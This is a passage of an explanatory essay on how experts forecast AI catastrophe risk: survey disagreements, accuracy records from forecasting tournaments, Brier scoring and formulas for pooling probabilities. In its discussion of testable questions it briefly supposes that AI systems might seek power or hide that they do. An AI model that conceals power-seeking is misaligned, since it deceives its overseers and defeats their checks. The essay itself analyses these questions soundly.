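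The difference between the 2% and the 10% may reflect more than the speed of AI progress. Forecasters who imagine rapid progress may also imagine an arms race between governments or weak regulation, either of which could raise the risk by itself. They may also assume that slow progress would result from strict safety rules, which could make AI safer in other ways. The figures therefore don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. The institute says only that such questions "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

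The adversarial collaboration had the same problem. A participant might think strict US AI laws would help and still say that a catastrophe was more likely if they passed, because Congress might pass them only after something alarming had happened. Participants also disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would be a bad sign. Ten of the 22 thought a year of growth above 15% before 2070 would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Some participants thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI.

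A question could come closer to identifying cause by changing only the speed of progress. For example, it could ask forecasters to imagine that an earthquake destroyed several chip factories and delayed AI by five years. Their answers would still be opinions about the effect, not measurements of it.

Answers to repeated LEAP questions also suggest that events can narrow disagreements that argument did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panelists twice rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans scores 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half. But people who agree that AI will have as much impact as electricity may still disagree about whether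 it threatens human life.

### Do skeptics simply not know the arguments?

Field's survey, answered mostly by academic researchers, also asked how far people agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

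Most people weren't simply alarmed or indifferent. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, which is consistent because someone can take a danger seriously and still think other people exaggerate it.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. Only 15% of people who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

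The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's survey tested this on a small scale by having each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random, ranging from an excerpt by Stuart Russell to a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 20 per text, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. But the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had read and discussed far more than one excerpt, and they hardly changed their views either. Ignorance of the arguments may explain why some researchers have no firm view, but it doesn't explain why the most informed skeptics remain unconvinced.

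### Company researchers and academics

Where people work also seems to matter. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They worried that it would amplify every other risk and that people could not keep up. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

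The 25 experts disagreed mostly about whether steady improvements to existing methods would be enough. Researchers at the leading companies tended to think so, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas for it, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones.

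Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said that they had seen earlier objections to AI progress fail one after another, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. One interviewee said that raising the subject in universities could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Skeptics said that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Company researchers themselves mentioned that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the leading companies. These explanations could all be true, but they don't show who is right about the technology.

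Field and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the split between companies and universities may look different in the wider field. The interviews were also about automated research, not catastrophe in general. Most usefully, the interviewers asked people what would change their minds. The most common answers concerned coding, such as an AI that could write 10,000 correct lines or work alone on a 40-hour project. AI systems have advanced a great deal since then, so interviewing the same people again would show whether they change their minds when their conditions are met.

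### Which questions could be tested soon?

Experiments cannot settle some of the dispute, such as whether a future in which AI rules kindly counts as a catastrophe. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. But experts' risk estimates also depend on several scientific questions, some of which could have better answers within a few years.

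| Question | Concerned view | Skeptical view | Can it be tested soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can existing methods produce AI that does research by itself? | Yes, with more computing power and modest changes | Something fundamental is missing | Yes, by giving systems longer and more original projects |
| Would automated research make progress explode? | Each system would speed up work on the next | Computing power, data and slow experiments would limit it | Partly, if companies share data on how much their research speeds up |
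| Do capable systems seek power whatever their goals? | Probably | It is possible, but the case is mostly theoretical | Yes for existing systems, though stronger ones may differ |
| Does training on human data instill human values? | It may only teach systems to imitate human behavior | It probably does to a large extent | Partly, by testing systems in situations unlike their training |
| Would society respond to warnings in time? | Competition will make developers careless | People will react as the danger becomes visible | Only as accidents happen |
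| Could an AI kill everyone? | Yes, if it were far more capable than humans | It would be extremely hard | No |

The first question is the easiest to track. METR measures the length of the longest software tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that AI systems can complete at least 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best result was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026, and that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 8. But the easiest questions to test aren't necessarily the most important for the risk. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration already agreed that AI would become very powerful, and the typical participant would hardly have changed their estimate after learning that AI had become good at coding.

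The third question matters more, but a negative result would be hard to interpret. If today's systems don't seek power, a skeptic could say the theory has failed, while a concerned researcher could say the systems are still too weak or have learned to hide it. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what a result would mean, and the search for cruxes was meant to produce that agreement.

### How far to move toward someone who disagrees

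Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Suppose two peers still disagree after discussing everything. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Before they check, neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so it seems obvious that both should become much less confident in their answers.

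Christensen and Adam Elga have defended the conciliatory view, on which the same applies to disagreements about harder subjects. If you thought beforehand that a peer was as likely as you to be right, you should move a long way toward their view, perhaps halfway, when you learn that they disagree. You can't dismiss their judgment because you think their answer is wrong, since that is what the two of you disagree about.

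Defenders of the steadfast view think a person may sometimes keep their opinion when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly has argued that what we should believe depends on what the evidence supports, and one of the two peers may have judged it correctly. If the arguments about AI support a 20% risk, someone who says 20% has reasoned well and would make their estimate worse by moving toward a person who reasoned badly. But the person who reasoned badly feels just as sure of having judged the evidence correctly. Conciliatory philosophers also have a problem, because many of their peers reject the conciliatory view, and following it seems to require becoming less confident in it.

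Both groups in the adversarial collaboration behaved steadfastly. Elga's version of the conciliatory view might partly excuse them, because it allows that people who disagree about many related matters may not regard each other as peers. Skeptics who think the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments too much have a reason to discount its estimates. But the concerned group can reply that skeptics trust the past too much, and neither group has shown that its way of reasoning works better for unprecedented events.

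Either group would have a better reason to discount the other's forecasts if it had an independent record of greater accuracy. So far neither does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the XPT's near-term questions. The case for moving at least some distance toward the other group's view therefore seems stronger than the case for staying put. It is weaker than in the restaurant example, because the two groups bring different experience to the question and nobody can check the answer.

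It is also unclear how far they should move, because "halfway" can be calculated in more than one way. The simple average of the two final medians, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which averages on a scale of ratios, gives about 1.7%. Even to reach the lower figure, the typical skeptic would have to multiply their estimate by 14.

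## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

We usually trust one forecaster over another because they have a better record. Nobody has a record on human extinction, but the same researchers and superforecasters have made predictions about how well AI would do at exams, poker and mathematical proofs, and we can now compare many of those with what happened.

### Scoring a probability

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. If she gave an AI system an 80% chance of passing an exam, her score is one of these:

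$$\text{It passes: }(0.8-1)^2=0.04$$

$$\text{It fails: }(0.8-0)^2=0.64$$

Her overall score is the average across all her questions, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

A forecaster can't improve her expected score by shading her answers. If her real credence is *q* and she reports *p*, she should expect a score of

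$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

The Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration does not measure. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which days will be wet. She scores 0.25. Another forecaster says "90%" on half of the days and "10%" on the others, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he gets a better score of 0.09 because he can tell wet days from dry ones.

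### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had answers, and the organizers scored the forecasts on those questions that September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
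|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Both groups would have done far better by saying 50% each time.

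The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected more change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress quickly.

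Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or numbers that change slowly.

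The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each long-run risk, so neither the worried nor the unworried can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. A real connection could still exist, because 38 questions measure a person's forecasting skill only roughly.

### What researchers foresaw in 2016

ESPAI has a longer record. In 2016 its respondents estimated when each of 32 narrow tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. In early 2023 a researcher at Rethink Priorities judged in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, compared with the roughly nine implied by the median forecasts.

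Respondents got the overall pace of progress about right. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner.

The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first. Someone who gave each of the 32 tasks a 31% chance, the share that AI actually achieved, would also have scored 0.21. That person would have needed to know the overall share in advance, and the grader's rounding of forecasts probably made the researchers look a little worse than they were. Still, a score of 0.21 does not show great foresight about particular tasks. AI progressed faster than respondents expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at playing games and controlling robots.

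Some individual forecasts were very accurate. Respondents gave AI an even chance of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2019, and that year a program called Pluribus beat top professionals. They expected AI to be able to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and ChatGPT came out a few months before then.

Other forecasts were too early. Respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a person by about 2022, and they were 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at Angry Birds by then. Neither had happened by early 2023. But hardly any laboratory was trying to win at Angry Birds, and under the survey's definition a task can be feasible even if nobody has done it.

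Grading such forecasts takes judgment. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander counted the history essay as achieved, but the Rethink Priorities researcher did not. A reader then had a history teacher mark one of ChatGPT's essays, and it got 5 out of 9.

### Worse forecasts in 2022

Alexander was very impressed by the 2016 forecasts until he compared them with those from 2022, when the ESPAI team asked about the same tasks again. He counted nine tasks that AI had achieved by 2023, all sooner than the 2022 respondents expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon.

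Part of this was unavoidable, because in 2023 it was too soon for a forecast of 2027 to have proved too early. But well-calibrated forecasters should have had at most about three surprises of that size among 32 tasks, and there were eight.

Respondents put some past achievements in the future. They expected AI to master poker in 2027, though Pluribus had done so in 2019. They did no better on five tasks that AI had not yet achieved, so their mistakes probably didn't come only from assuming that a question about something AI could already do must be a trick. They expected those five tasks to take between four and ten years, but by Alexander's count, ChatGPT achieved them about three months after the survey closed.

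Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for the difficulty of the problem, rather than predicting a date. Someone who thinks a problem is hard but solvable may say "six years" whether the year is 2016 or 2022. The answers fit this idea fairly well, since the surveys were six years apart and the typical predicted date moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky that AI reached the middling tasks on schedule.

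### The 2023 milestones three years later

The 2023 respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists the other six. Four of those appear below, along with two tasks that respondents expected much sooner.

| Task | Even chance by | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Done |
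| Routinely devise and prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2045 | Proving them: done. Devising them: less clear |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write it up for a leading conference | 2042 | Probably close, but most such work has human supervision |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | No known case |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 or sooner | Done |
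| Download an open language model and improve it with further training | 2028 or sooner | Done |

The largest errors were in mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Researchers had expected something like this around 2050, about 24 years later.

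As worded, the task had to be done without further human input, and people dispute how much OpenAI's system relied on human work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

In October OpenAI also posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz says in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This comes close to the second task in the table. But people chose the problems, so it remains unclear whether AI can also come up with theorems worth proving.

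A forecast of an even chance by 2050 can still allow for 2026. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance over 27 years would imply about a 7% chance in the first three. One 7% event is not very surprising, but several large surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although the two mathematical tasks are so similar that they hardly count as separate surprises.

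This comparison is also biased toward finding that researchers were too cautious. Only three years have passed since the survey, so a task they expected in the 2040s could have come early but cannot yet be late. AI may well learn to wire a house later than they expected. Forecasts from the 2016 survey have had more time to prove wrong in either direction, and the mistakes about laundry and Angry Birds are a reason not to assume that AI always beats expectations.

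Forecasts of more general abilities have been unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, while forecasts for the narrow tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Expectations had previously shifted in the opposite direction. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. New evidence is unlikely to explain such large shifts in opposite directions within seven years, so the date is probably a loose impression. The title of a newer survey report from AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that expectations have moved earlier again.

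Even forecasts for the same year can underestimate the pace of AI progress. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel what METR's measure of software task length would be at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5, but the Mythos preview had nearly reached that level before the survey closed.

### From two years to eighty

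If a forecaster has an excellent record on questions that took two years to resolve, there is a reasonable case for trusting her more about 2100, because her short-term and long-term forecasts may come from the same view of the world. For example, someone who thinks AI is about to run out of training data will predict modest test scores for next year and perhaps little danger from AI this century. If the scores turn out much higher, something is wrong with the view behind both predictions.

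The XPT results show how strong this argument could be. The experts gave the four AI results in the first table higher probabilities than the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply each group's four probabilities. The experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. Anyone who had thought the two groups' views of AI equally likely to be right would then favor the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

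Some skills may also carry over from short-term forecasts to long-term ones, such as judging whether a trend is likely to continue and not saying 95% when you mean 70%. The Rethink Priorities researcher cites some evidence that forecasting skill carries over between topics, but found none either way on whether it carries over from short-term to long-term forecasts.

The first objection is that the factor of 65 treats the four results as independent, when much the same progress in language models produced all of them. A forecaster who underestimated that progress would have been wrong four times for one reason. If we count the results as a single surprise, the evidence favors the experts by a factor of only about 2 to 4.

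There are also few results to judge by, and the questions that resolve first are unrepresentative. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters, has the same problem. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and have plenty of data, while the longer-range ones are still pending. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in saying this, but any recent test will have the same problem.

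Short-run questions may reward forecasters for assuming that nothing will change. That assumption was hard to beat in the XPT, but a forecaster who always makes it will give a low probability to any unprecedented event, and her record will look very good until such an event happens.

Scoring also does little to distinguish between small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of an event is 3%, which was the median AI expert's estimate for extinction from AI by 2100. A forecaster who says 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate, would have an expected Brier score only 0.0007 worse than one who says 3%. To find out which figure was closer, we would need about a hundred separate possible events of this kind. If 3% were right, we would expect about three to happen, with only a 5% chance of none. We will never have that many events like extinction, and questions about robots and test scores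 can't replace them.

AI may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander describes an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points across all questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. But the site may have chosen harder questions about AI.

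A good record on short-run forecasts seems to be some reason to trust a person's forecasts of what AI will be able to do in five or ten years, but very little reason to trust their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100. Surveys could make such records easier to collect by including short-run questions. The 2018 survey behind *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) included four about the next three years, such as whether cars that drive themselves everywhere would be available by the end of 2021. If every survey did this, readers could compare the long-run views of respondents who did well on the short-run questions with those of respondents who did badly.

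### Being wrong about capability and being wrong about danger

It is tempting to argue that people who underestimated AI must also have underestimated its risk. That doesn't follow. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems, the risk by 2100 is

$$P(\text{catastrophe})=P(\text{powerful AI})\times P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{powerful AI})$$

A surprise about capability mainly affects the first factor. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, for example, already thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100. If they became certain of it and nothing else changed, their median estimate of an existential catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Their estimate was low almost entirely because of the second factor, which covers what goals such systems would have and whether people could keep control of them, and a proof about fluid flow provides little evidence about either.

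Faster progress can also affect the second factor, because it leaves less time to prepare. Someone who expected slow progress, and who agrees with the LEAP panel that rapid progress is much riskier, should now be considerably more worried. So should anyone who was calm mainly because they thought powerful AI was a long way off.

But a surprise can also make people safer by alarming them, as some of the concerned participants in the collaboration thought GPT-4 had done. Forecasters who misjudged how fast AI would improve may also have overestimated or underestimated how well developers would learn to control it.

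The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, that would count strongly against both groups' forecasts, especially the superforecasters', but it would not settle whether such a system was dangerous.

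## How can many answers be combined into one measure?

Track records give little reason to prefer one person's estimate of extinction risk to another's, so anyone who wants a single figure has to combine many people's answers. Researchers call this aggregation. Applying a different formula to the same answers can change the result by a factor of nearly four.

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median is 5% and the mean is 17.2%. Forecasters often use a third formula, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To get the geometric mean, multiply the five odds, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability:

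$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.999}\cdot\frac{0.01}{0.99}\cdot\frac{0.05}{0.95}\cdot\frac{0.2}{0.8}\cdot\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/5}\approx 0.0457,\qquad \frac{0.0457}{1.0457}\approx 4.4\%$$

The three formulas respond very differently when one expert has a change of heart.

| Change | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| The most skeptical expert goes from 0.1% to one in a million | 5% | 17.2% | 1.1% |
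| The middle expert goes from 5% to 10% | 10% | 18.2% | 5.0% |
| The most worried expert goes from 60% to 95% | 5% | 24.2% | 7.1% |

If one of the five experts becomes a thousand times more skeptical, the mean doesn't visibly change, but the geometric mean falls to a quarter of its value. If that expert said 0%, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the other four said. This is a serious problem for surveys. In the 2022 ESPAI, a quarter of those who answered the five-way question said 0%, so an analyst using the geometric mean would have to replace those zeros with some small number. Choosing 0.1% instead of one in a million would make the combined odds 5.6 times higher.

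The choice of formula can also affect the result more than adding a thousand respondents would. In the 2023 ESPAI, a thousand more answers to the basic extinction question would have cut the sampling error of the mean from about 1.2 percentage points to 0.9, but the mean and the median differed by 11 points.

### What each formula assumes

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each formula gives the correct probability. Averaging is right when one of several alternatives is true and nobody knows which. In their example, a question about "Cambridge" may refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall chance that it is true is 55%. Likewise, if each of the five experts has a different theory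 of how advanced AI will behave, and each theory is equally likely to be the right one, the chance of a catastrophe is 17.2%.

The geometric mean treats the experts as having different amounts of evidence about the same question. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), if the experts all started from the same probability, the result is what someone would believe after seeing evidence of average strength. *Geometric Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, gives the example of a coin that may be biased. You see 70 heads in 100 tosses, and a friend sees 30 heads in another 100. If you combine your beliefs about the bias geometrically, the result is what you would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. That gets the proportion of heads right, but the two of you have seen 200 tosses, so you should be more confident.

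The median does not depend on any theory about the experts' evidence. Extreme answers have little effect on it, but this also means it would still be 5% if the two most worried experts had said 6% and 7%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean, partly because the results of the alternative, the geometric mean of odds, may not add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of roughly 97%. The essay also argues that probabilities are the right scale for decisions. Someone who would lose $1 billion in a catastrophe, and who thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, should expect to lose $172 million, based on the mean, not the $44 million based on the geometric mean.

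One reader replied with an example about a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which would wrongly suggest that a ticket is a very good investment. Another reader pointed out that medians and averages of log odds (equivalent to the geometric mean of odds) have consistently outperformed averages of probabilities on single yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus.

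These are good reasons not to use the mean everywhere, but on Metaculus most people can look up much the same facts, and the questions are soon answered. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk also shared most of their evidence after eight weeks of debate, yet their medians still differed by a factor of more than 150. They disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, which is closer to the case of several rival theories. The mean therefore seems the better choice for someone who has to act on a probability of AI catastrophe and can't tell which side is right. Using it still means assuming that each expert's theory is equally likely to be correct, which nobody has shown.

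Sometimes the best combined estimate lies outside the range of the experts' estimates. If three doctors use different tests and each puts the chance of an infection at 80%, the chance given all three tests is probably higher than 80%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites work showing that averages of probabilities are typically not extreme enough. Some forecasters therefore "extremize" a combined estimate by moving it toward 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that a small adjustment of this kind is more likely to help than to harm.

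Extremizing estimates of AI catastrophe would be risky. Squaring the combined odds, a strong form of extremizing, would lower the five experts' combined estimate from 4.4% to 0.2%. That makes sense if a person with no evidence would say 50%, because 4.4% then reflects a lot of evidence of safety. But if that person would say 1%, 4.4% reflects evidence of danger, and the adjustment should raise the estimate.

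### Splitting the spread

For the same five answers, the equation that splits total variance into individual uncertainty and disagreement gives

$$\underbrace{0.143}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{0.092}_{\text{individual uncertainty}}+\underbrace{0.051}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

About 64% of the total is individual uncertainty and 36% is disagreement. This is close to the split in the 2023 ESPAI.

But this split depends almost entirely on the worried experts. The two who said 20% and 60% account for 87% of the individual uncertainty. If the most skeptical expert changed their answer from 0.1% to one in a million, neither share would visibly change. The calculation can show whether people who take the risk seriously are sure of it, but not whether skeptics think the risk is small or practically zero.

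Researchers can learn more by asking for forecasts under different assumptions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study by academic economists and the Forecasting Research Institute that focused on the economy rather than catastrophe. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, smaller groups of AI specialists and superforecasters, and a larger sample of the public forecast quantities such as economic growth and employment.

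Each economist gave a best estimate of growth, a low figure that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. They did this once for their overall view and once assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. They also said how likely they thought rapid progress was. The team fitted a curve to each economist's figures and combined the curves, then split the variance of the combined forecast into four parts.

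| Source of variance in economists' forecasts of growth by 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the pace | 0.3% |

Individual uncertainty therefore made up about 84% of the total and disagreement about 16%. Individual uncertainty also made up most of the total on most of the other questions, though for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050 the split was about 60 to 40.

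The table also shows that economists would disagree about growth nearly as much even if they agreed on how fast AI would advance. They differed over how quickly firms would adopt AI and whether new jobs would replace old ones. In the adversarial collaboration on catastrophe, both sides likewise expected powerful AI but disagreed about what it would do.

The exact shares should be treated with some caution. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress may have had different AI systems in mind, so some of the disagreement about growth may be disagreement about AI. They also capped growth at 10% a year when combining the forecasts, which reduces the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth. The 84% also can't be assumed to apply to forecasts of AI catastrophe. The share varies a lot even among forecasts about AI progress and adoption, and it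 was only 49% across the LEAP questions that allowed a range.

### Giving better experts more weight

All of these calculations can give some experts more weight than others. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed what is now called the classical model, which sets the weights by testing the experts. They answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their own field, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. For each question, the experts give a best estimate and a range they are 90% sure contains the true value.

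The organizers then score each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. To be statistically accurate over many questions, an expert should give ranges that miss the truth about one time in ten, and best estimates that are too low about as often as too high. The informativeness score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert who says that between 0 and 10,000 people will fall ill may be right every time but isn't much help. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, and sometimes the best expert gets all of it.

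In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. For each study, they weighted the experts by their performance on 80% of the test questions and checked the weights on the rest. These performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and the advantage was largest on panels that included a very accurate expert. Cooke was evaluating his own method, but the data are public.

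Much of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. Their best estimates averaged 533, but combining their full ranges gave a figure close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, averaging best estimates produced errors 46% larger than combining ranges with equal weights, and 65% larger than combining them with performance weights.

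Cooke and colleagues also warn against averaging the ends of experts' ranges. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives an equally narrow range of 5 to 6, which each expert thinks has at most a 10% chance of being right. For their main results, Karger and colleagues similarly used the median of the low figures and the median of the high figures, and they cite evidence that this may be more accurate. For economists' forecasts of growth by 2030 with rapid AI progress, their method gives a range of 1.2% to 5.5%, while combining the full forecasts gives 1.2% to 6.4%.

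Officials used the classical model to help make decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and researchers have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. But researchers still disagree about how to combine experts' answers. In *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) responded to critics who proposed a different method for the ice-sheet estimates.

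Suitable test questions are very hard to find for AI catastrophe. A volcanologist can answer questions about past eruptions, but there have been no AI catastrophes to ask about. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes the same difficulty with any event that nobody has observed and whose causes are poorly understood. Organizers could ask about AI systems' test scores, accidents or how well safety methods work, but experts who answer those questions accurately may not be accurate about catastrophe.

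Some evidence also suggests that such weights would change little. Weights move the mean only if the people who get more weight tend to give higher or lower answers than the others. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so weighting participants by accuracy would hardly have changed the average estimate of extinction risk. But on a small panel, weights could change the mean a lot by chance. If the best test-taker among the five experts got all the weight, the combined answer could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 60%.

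### A thousand witnesses, or ten?

If a thousand people each see a car run a red light, the driver almost certainly ran it, but if one person saw it and told 999 others, there is still only one witness. AI researchers are somewhere in between because they have seen many of the same systems and headlines, and those who know the arguments about AI risk often learned them from the same few authors.

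Suppose that every researcher's estimate is off by about the same amount, and that the errors of any two researchers have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of *n* answers is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{independent}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If researchers' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand answers give about as much information as ten independent ones, and even a million would give no more than ten. Nobody can measure this correlation for AI catastrophe, because that would require knowing the true risk. Cooke and colleagues cite work finding that few experts on earlier panels in other fields had strongly correlated errors. But even a weak correlation matters, and it is probably higher on a question where nobody finds out that they were wrong.

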